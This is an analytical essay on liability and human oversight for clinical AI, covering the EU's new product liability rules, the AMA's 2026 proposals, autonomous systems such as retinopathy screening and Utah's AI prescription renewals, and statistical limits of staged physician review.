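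No court has found the company at fault. On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected the company's petition in a dispute over redacted parts of documents in the litigation. The ruling is relevant to the first obstacle on Cohen's list, though it does not decide what caused the injuries. The display could have been wrong because of the AI, the tracking of the instruments or the way the hospital set up the system, and patients need the company's records to find out which.

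Bettelheim quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who takes the more confident view that American courts are coming to hold AI companies responsible for the behaviour of the systems they build and deploy. The Alabama case shows that this trend is not uniform in medicine. Medical Brief also reports that Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford and a co-author of Cohen's report, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues. She may be right, but courts can do so only as suitable cases reach them.

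### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes claims against developers easier. It replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive covers software and AI systems, whether they run inside a scanner or on a remote server. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 law still applies to earlier products.

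The directive imposes strict liability, which means that the patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. He has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several provisions address the obstacles that American patients face:

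- If the patient presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The developer can then try to prove otherwise.
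- A developer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, if it comes from an update, or from the lack of a safety update, under the developer's control.
- A contract can't limit or exclude the developer's liability to the patient.

Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm also doesn't reduce the developer's liability. If a defective model and a careless radiologist together caused a missed cancer, the developer can't use the radiologist's mistake to pay the patient less. The developer could still argue that the radiologist was the sole cause, and it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

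The directive makes it easier to prove a defect, but strict liability doesn't make a developer pay for every wrong output. The model in the screening example misses 5 of the 50 patients with the disease. If the developer disclosed the model's 90% sensitivity and no better model was available, the software may well provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and therefore not be defective. A patient whose disease the model missed would then have a weak claim against the developer, and also against the doctor if she read the scan with reasonable care.

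The presumption based on broken safety rules will also take time to reach its full effect, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to medical devices only from August 2028. Until then, patients will have to rely mainly on existing device law.

National law still governs negligence claims against hospitals and doctors. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with those claims by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. As a result, a patient may get more help from EU law in suing the company that built a sepsis model than in suing the hospital that set the threshold too high.

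### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA) published several documents on AI and liability in the autumn of 2026. The first, dated 13 October, is a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its general principle, as Kallur summarises it in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Philosophers use similar conditions to judge whether people are morally responsible.

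On 29 October, the AMA released a liability framework, presenting it as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation. The issue brief assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

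The association's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further on 9 November. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation. It wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim reports that it also wants to protect physicians who use a tool as intended, and to hold hospitals, insurers and vendors liable when the required use of a product leads to harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

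Three days later, the association and the Federation of State Medical Boards published the proceedings of a joint forum. The announcement, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026), lists priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. The boards' involvement matters because a law protecting a doctor from lawsuits wouldn't by itself protect her licence.

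The association represents physicians, so it has an interest in these proposals. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* reports that the association has lobbied against new physician liability for the use of AI. That interest doesn't make its arguments wrong. If a hospital requires a doctor to use a triage tool and the tool delays a patient's care without the doctor's knowledge, the hospital, not the doctor, had control over the delay. Banning clauses that pass the cost of a developer's errors to others would also leave that cost with the developer, who is best able to fix the model.

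Protecting doctors who reject an AI's advice would counteract the pressure that mock jurors put on them to agree with it. But together, the proposals could protect a doctor whether she follows the AI or rejects it. A doctor who dismisses every alarm without looking, or accepts every result unchecked, should not escape liability just because an AI was involved. Lawmakers could prevent this by protecting only doctors who examined the evidence and had a reasonable basis for their decision, which is close to what negligence law already requires. The main change would then be to tell jurors that disagreeing with an AI is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

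Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform. They argue, Bettelheim reports, that opaque systems make flaws hard to identify. That is a fair point about flaws in the model, but only the hospital can see how its staff use the output. Device makers have so far concentrated on regulation. AdvaMed, their American trade association, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Less monitoring would leave patients with less evidence if they sued.

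Patients have no comparable organisation in this debate, but KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) describes polling in which more adults were open to health uses of AI if a human did a final review. That review also gives patients a doctor or hospital to sue. Protecting the doctor from liability helps patients only if they can claim from someone else, so the proposed insurance requirement for AI companies may matter more to them than the protection for physicians.

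Some patients take medical advice directly from an AI, without a doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a 2026 suit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect people who ask its chatbot for health advice. OpenAI can't argue that a clinician made the final decision, so the court may have to consider what the company itself owed the patient.

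## AI that acts without a clinician's approval

An autonomous system's output takes effect without a clinician approving the case, whereas a chatbot that gives medical advice leaves the user to act on it. A few autonomous systems already refer patients, change their doses or renew their prescriptions. These systems are a problem for premise 1 of the argument for explainability, that a clinician must be responsible for the decision, because no clinician has decided about the individual patient.

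### Testing eyes for retinopathy

The oldest of these systems is the classifier for diabetic retinopathy first sold as IDx-DR and later as LumineticsCore. An assistant in a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it recommends a referral to an eye specialist; otherwise, it recommends another test in 12 months. No doctor looks at the photographs first. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a trial with 900 participants in primary care clinics, in which Michael Abràmoff and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. At that sensitivity, the software misses about one in eight patients with more than mild retinopathy.

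The FDA authorised the software only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The clinic's doctor has to choose suitable patients and make sure that those with a positive result see a specialist. The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the result and carries malpractice insurance. This division of responsibility is sensible because most primary care doctors aren't trained to grade photographs of the retina, so their approval would add little.

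The company can accept this liability partly because the task is narrow. The software looks for one disease and gives one of two answers, and a trial has measured how often each is wrong, so an insurer can estimate what the errors will cost. A language model that answers almost any question is much harder to insure on these terms.

### Insulin doses within a doctor's limits

The FDA cleared UpDoc in 2025. The system tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, according to the physician Rajiva Gupta in *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* (Hindustan Times). Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

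Suppose a doctor starts a patient on 10 units of insulin a day. She authorises the software to add 2 units every three days while his morning blood sugar is above 130 mg/dL, up to a maximum of 40 units. If a reading falls below 70, the software must stop and send him to the clinic. The software could raise his dose 15 times in 45 days without the doctor seeing any of the increases. But she chose the rule for this patient and can work out in advance the most the software could do.

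The main benefit is speed, because patients often wait weeks for an appointment to have a doctor adjust their dose. In 2023, Ashwin Nayak and colleagues at Stanford reported a 32-patient trial of a similar voice assistant. Patients who used it reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care. The trial was far too small to show how often such a system causes dangerously low blood sugar.

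### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah gave AI wider authority by setting aside some of its rules so that a company called Doctronic could use it to renew prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the system checks the patient's identity and location, then asks about symptoms, side effects, missed doses, changes in health and other medicines. If it finds a drug interaction or another warning sign, it passes the request to a clinician. Otherwise, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy.

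The system can renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines for long-term conditions, but it can't start a new treatment or change an existing one. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the list of medicines excludes pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions are sent to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 once they have been sent. After that, a clinician is involved only when the system's rules require it.

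Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a suspension in April. They had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. The state declined. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it found that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care" and pointed out that physicians were still overseeing it. The state later dropped two drugs from the list.

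The state has published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which for 1,000 requests would mean:

| What the AI recommended | What the reviewing physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
| Renewal | More information was necessary, such as a lab result | 65 |
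| Passing the case to a physician | This was appropriate | 193 |
| Passing the case to a physician | This was overcautious | 87 |

The 65 requests in the second row matter most for the later stages, when patients would receive the medicine before a physician could ask for the missing test. The physicians may also have missed some problems because they judged the renewals from the information the AI had gathered.

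Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives later figures, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Of 2,317 requests between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600. Thirteen of the renewals under review raised safety concerns, and in each case both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its results for the state. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every refill in early July, so there is little evidence yet about how the system performs when no doctor reviews its decisions first.

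Responsibility for a wrong renewal is less clear than responsibility for an error by the retinopathy software. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies. But Nonalgorithmic also cites a JAMA Internal Medicine commentary in which Jaiswal and colleagues report that the company's terms of service deny that a physician–patient relationship exists, cap damages and require individual arbitration. They count five parties who share responsibility, including the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. The state also released the company from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request, which could leave a patient without the evidence needed for a claim.

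Utah has extended the approach to first prescriptions. Since 5 October, an app from Nolla Health has scanned patients' faces, scored their acne and prescribed one of eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and weekly for the next 400. After that, a physician will check at least 10% once a month. The state has also signed agreements with two large health systems to test AI tools, with outside evaluators, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

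### When approval adds errors

Some researchers think that requiring a doctor's approval will soon harm patients. In August 2026, a viewpoint in JAMA argued that AI working alone is likely to give better care in cognitive tasks than physicians working with or without AI. Neal Khosla, who runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla, who founded an investment firm, are among its authors, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Both may have a financial interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't determine whether the reasoning is sound.

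In the screening example, a doctor who spoiled too many right outputs by rejecting them made more errors than one who accepted everything. In general, approval reduces the number of errors only if:

share of wrong outputs corrected × (1 − accuracy) > share of right outputs spoiled × accuracy

As the AI becomes more accurate, a doctor has fewer wrong outputs to correct and more right ones that they could mistakenly change. The table shows what this requires of a doctor who mistakenly changes only 2% of the right outputs.

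| Accuracy of the AI alone | Share of its errors she must correct to break even |
|---|---|
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 98% | 98% |

In the automation bias experiments, doctors often accepted a large share of wrong outputs, so a doctor could easily fall short of 38%. But these figures, like the totals in the screening example, count all errors equally, so requiring approval can still be worthwhile if it prevents the most harmful ones.

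There is fairly strong evidence outside medicine that people make good AI perform worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

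Gupta cites an analysis of 52 medical studies in which clinicians with AI scored seven percentage points higher overall than clinicians alone, which is a good reason to give clinicians AI. But fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, so there is reason to doubt that adding a clinician always improves on the AI, though a team that only matches the AI does no harm. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored slightly higher than both groups of physicians who used it.

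### The MIRA study

Those studies mostly tested AI that answers questions. MIRA, an AI agent from TU Dresden and other institutions, can also gather its own information and act on it. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes how researchers rebuilt more than 500 real cases in a simulated emergency department. MIRA questioned a virtual patient whose answers came from the real patient's notes. It could then choose from over 85,000 actions, such as ordering a scan, prescribing a drug or admitting the patient. Physicians worked through cases with the same tools.

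MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for the physicians, a difference of about 30 cases. The study appeared in Nature in June 2026, and The Decoder points out that MIRA's underlying model was already outdated by then, so a newer version might do better.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) collects comments from independent experts. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the physicians, which could explain some of its advantage. Most of that advantage came from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis. MIRA and the physicians both did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, which are much more common reasons to visit an emergency department, and the gap between them was smallest there. Xing's colleague Midhun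 Parakkal Unni adds that the language model may have been trained on papers based on the same hospital records.

The more serious limitation for the argument about approval is that the study compared MIRA with physicians, not with physicians who could review MIRA's decisions. A physician who is less accurate overall might still notice that MIRA had misread one patient's history. Jakob Kather, who led the research, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot and expects physicians to keep ultimate responsibility. That comparison also raises a concern, because before Air France flight 447 crashed, its autopilot disconnected and left control to pilots who had had little practice flying without it.

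### Diagnoses and outcomes

A better diagnosis helps only if it leads to better treatment. Gupta cites a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. There may still have been a modest benefit that the trial did not detect, especially if treatment rarely failed in either group. But there are also ordinary reasons why better diagnoses might not improve outcomes. Many infections clear up regardless of the diagnosis, two different diagnoses may call for the same drug, and a patient who can't afford the drug gains nothing from the right diagnosis. The heart attack drugs and the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen are earlier cases in which a promising intermediate result did not lead to better care.

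Simulations also leave out information that never reaches the record. Alawi Alsheikh-Ali, director general of the Dubai Health Authority, gives an example in Gulf News' *DHA chief says responsibility for AI mistakes will depend*. A doctor asks a man whether he has chest pain, and he says no. In one version he means it. In another, his expression suggests otherwise, and in a third his wife interrupts to say that he is in denial again. A transcript of his answer would be the same each time. MIRA's virtual patients could answer only from a clinician's notes, so a clinician had already interpreted any such cues.

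Google's AMIE, the other system Nature reported on that day, shows how much the setting can matter. In 100 simulated cases, each spanning several visits, it performed about as well as 21 primary care physicians, and in some respects better. But Xing points out that in an earlier study with real patients, the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

Most of these tests also leave out what the patient wants. The finding that AI alone is more accurate doesn't apply to choices that depend on the patient's values, such as whether to take a blood thinner. It applies best to tasks like grading a photograph of the retina, where those values don't affect the answer.

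Doctronic's founders reply that AI renewals should be compared with the care people actually get. In a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, they argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk", because patients go without medicine when they can't get a renewal in time. The comparison is fair, and a trial of AI renewals against ordinary ones could test their claim. Their figure of 125,000 deaths a year from patients not taking their medicines as prescribed is weaker support, since people also stop taking medicines because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness, which faster renewals don't solve.

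### Errors that repeat

An error about a drug interaction endangers more patients in renewal software than in one doctor's practice, because the software repeats it for every patient it serves who takes those drugs together, in every state where the company operates, until somebody notices. Reviewing a few hundred cases may not reveal the error.

Suppose the physicians in Utah had found no errors at all in the first 250 renewals of some group of medicines. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because:

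(1 − 0.012)^250 ≈ 0.05

If the true error rate were 1.2%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 250 cases, and 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 mistakes. If the next 1,000 cases were also free of errors, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.24%, or 240 mistakes per 100,000 renewals. A danger confined to one kind of patient is harder to find. If it affects one patient in 500, there is about a 61% chance that the first 250 cases include no such patient.

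Monthly spot checks have the same weakness. If Nolla's app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them contained a rare error, a physician who checked a random 10% would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of them. This may be acceptable for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but the same schedule would be reckless for insulin.

Once somebody finds an error in software, one update can correct it for everyone, whereas retraining thousands of doctors takes years. This advantage depends on patients being able to report harm, on somebody looking for patterns in the reports, and on the system having the relevant data. Jaiswal and colleagues found no public evidence that Doctronic's system has access to lab results or doctors' notes, although some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests to be used safely.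 They point out that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

### Authority earned by evidence

Between approving every case and approving none, there is room for a system to gain authority gradually. The AMA's framework of 13 October takes this position. As Kallur summarises it, authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", and can change as the evidence, the risk or the technology does. The framework asks four things about an AI agent:

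1. What clinical function does it perform, for which patients and in what setting?
2. What evidence shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
3. What may it do, and under what oversight?
4. Who is responsible for the risks and the outcomes?

Hospitals should return to the second and third questions as they monitor the agent. The more harm a failure could do, the stricter the review of the evidence should be.

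All four questions have good answers for the retinopathy software. For Doctronic, the first has a clear answer, since the state specified which drugs it may renew, but the evidence so far is mostly that physicians agreed with it. Agreement is a weak measure when the physicians depend on the AI for their information. The state can cancel the trial if it fails to meet safety benchmarks, so in principle the company has to keep meeting them to retain its authority. Utah's staged reviews follow the AMA's principle in form, but they are based on the number of cases reviewed. Whether the system has earned more freedom depends on the results of its 250 reviews, not on their completion.

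The AMA does not yet go as far as its principle would allow. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools shouldn't practise medicine on their own, and he doubts that they can meet the standards doctors do. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports an AMA policy that AI for diagnosis or prescribing must work within a physician-led team. Yet the AMA has proposed a billing framework for analyses that algorithms produce without a physician's involvement, according to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. These positions are compatible if a physician still decides what to do with the analysis. If evidence showed that some physician-led teams did worse than the AI alone, the AMA would have to choose between its policy and its principle.

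### The clinician's veto

A clinician can also keep control through a veto. A prescription then goes ahead unless she objects, instead of waiting for her approval. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which an algorithm prescribed a drug to prevent a dangerous complication of transplants, subject to a physician's veto. A veto takes less of the doctor's time, but it makes automation bias more dangerous, because a prescription she is too busy to check goes ahead anyway.

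LaRocco and colleagues propose three minimum conditions for AI that prescribes. First, its confidence must be well calibrated, and it must stop and refer the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. Second, it must show the clinician why it is uncertain. Third, it must record how it reached each decision, so that others can audit it and assign liability.

The second condition separates two kinds of uncertainty. Sometimes the evidence doesn't favour one treatment over another, and the system can usefully show the options. At other times, the system has seen too few similar patients, so any suggestion could mislead the doctor. The researchers think the system should show only the patient's data in that case.

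In a survey of 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs, 67.4% would not permit AI to prescribe without a calibrated way of handing uncertain cases to a clinician. When the evidence was balanced, 71.0% wanted to see the competing options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. When the system lacked experience with such patients, 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% wanted no recommendation. Only 5.3% thought AI companies should set the confidence level below which a case goes to a clinician.

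Support among the clinicians surveyed was low for AI that prescribes without a clinician's signature. It reached 23.5% for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, which is close to what Utah allows, and was 5% or less for new prescriptions. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, so other clinicians may be more or less willing. Clinicians also have a professional interest in keeping the right to prescribe, but their worries about safety may still be justified.

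LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions would remove much of what people mean by autonomy. I think this is a strength where the risk is high, but the proposal relies heavily on calibration. A system can be well calibrated on average and still be confidently wrong about a patient whose failing kidneys appear only in a lab report it can't open. Some of the cases that most need a doctor's review may therefore never reach her.

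### Setting limits without seeing cases

A doctor who authorises software to increase insulin up to 40 units is responsible for that limit, for her choice of patient and for the instruction to stop at low glucose readings, because she controlled all of these and could know what might follow. If the software adds insulin after a reading of 60 despite her instruction to stop, she could no more have prevented the error than she could prevent a pharmacy from dispensing the wrong bottle, and the developer should answer for the harm.

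Blame is harder to assign when everybody's instructions work as written. Suppose the patient's kidneys begin to fail in the second month. His body now clears insulin more slowly, so a dose well within the limit becomes too high, and he collapses before any reading has triggered the stop. The doctor never saw the increase that harmed him. Whether she is to blame depends on whether she should have ordered kidney tests when she set the limits, or arranged for somebody to review him after a month. Setting limits includes deciding how long they remain safe, and a doctor who never reviews them has neglected part of the task.

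This responsibility resembles that of the people who chose the threshold in the sepsis example. It can be real even if a doctor sets limits for hundreds of patients, but she needs to know how often the software errs within those limits, receive reports of harm, and have the power to tighten the limits or stop the system.

Utah's renewals lack a clinician in this position. The doctor who wrote the original prescription chose the drug and the dose, but she did not agree to let Doctronic renew it and may not know that it has. One respondent to the survey by LaRocco and colleagues pointed out that clinicians who no longer receive refill requests can't track when a patient is due for a visit. It would be unfair to hold the doctor responsible for a renewal she might have refused. Most of the responsibility belongs to the state, which chose the stages of review and which drugs qualify, and to the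 company, which profits from the renewals and built the checks.

*Beyond the Exam*, an article on the governance of medical AI, argues that performance is the wrong test for such systems and that we should first ask whether an AI can be held accountable as a physician can. It can't, but a person or an organisation can be accountable for it, as Digital Diagnostics is for its AI's readings of the retina. The patient also needs to be able to contact whoever is accountable, because an insurance payment doesn't provide an explanation of what went wrong.

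The survey suggests that clinicians would accept part of this responsibility when they have a real say. Respondents rated how responsible each of five parties was for a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had prescribed. In every version of the story, they held the organisations more responsible than the individuals. They held the clinician slightly more responsible when the AI was unsure about the prescription she agreed to than when it was confident. The difference was only 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5, so it is weak support for the researchers' view that clinicians accept more liability when they understand the AI's uncertainty.

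Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. For the first 100 patients, the name can indicate that a clinician reviewed the prescription. Once a physician checks only one prescription in ten, usually no clinician will have made a judgement about the patient, but a patient who has a bad reaction will reasonably assume that the person named on the label chose the drug. Utah could avoid this by having the label name the company as the prescriber and give the name and phone number of a physician who oversees the system.
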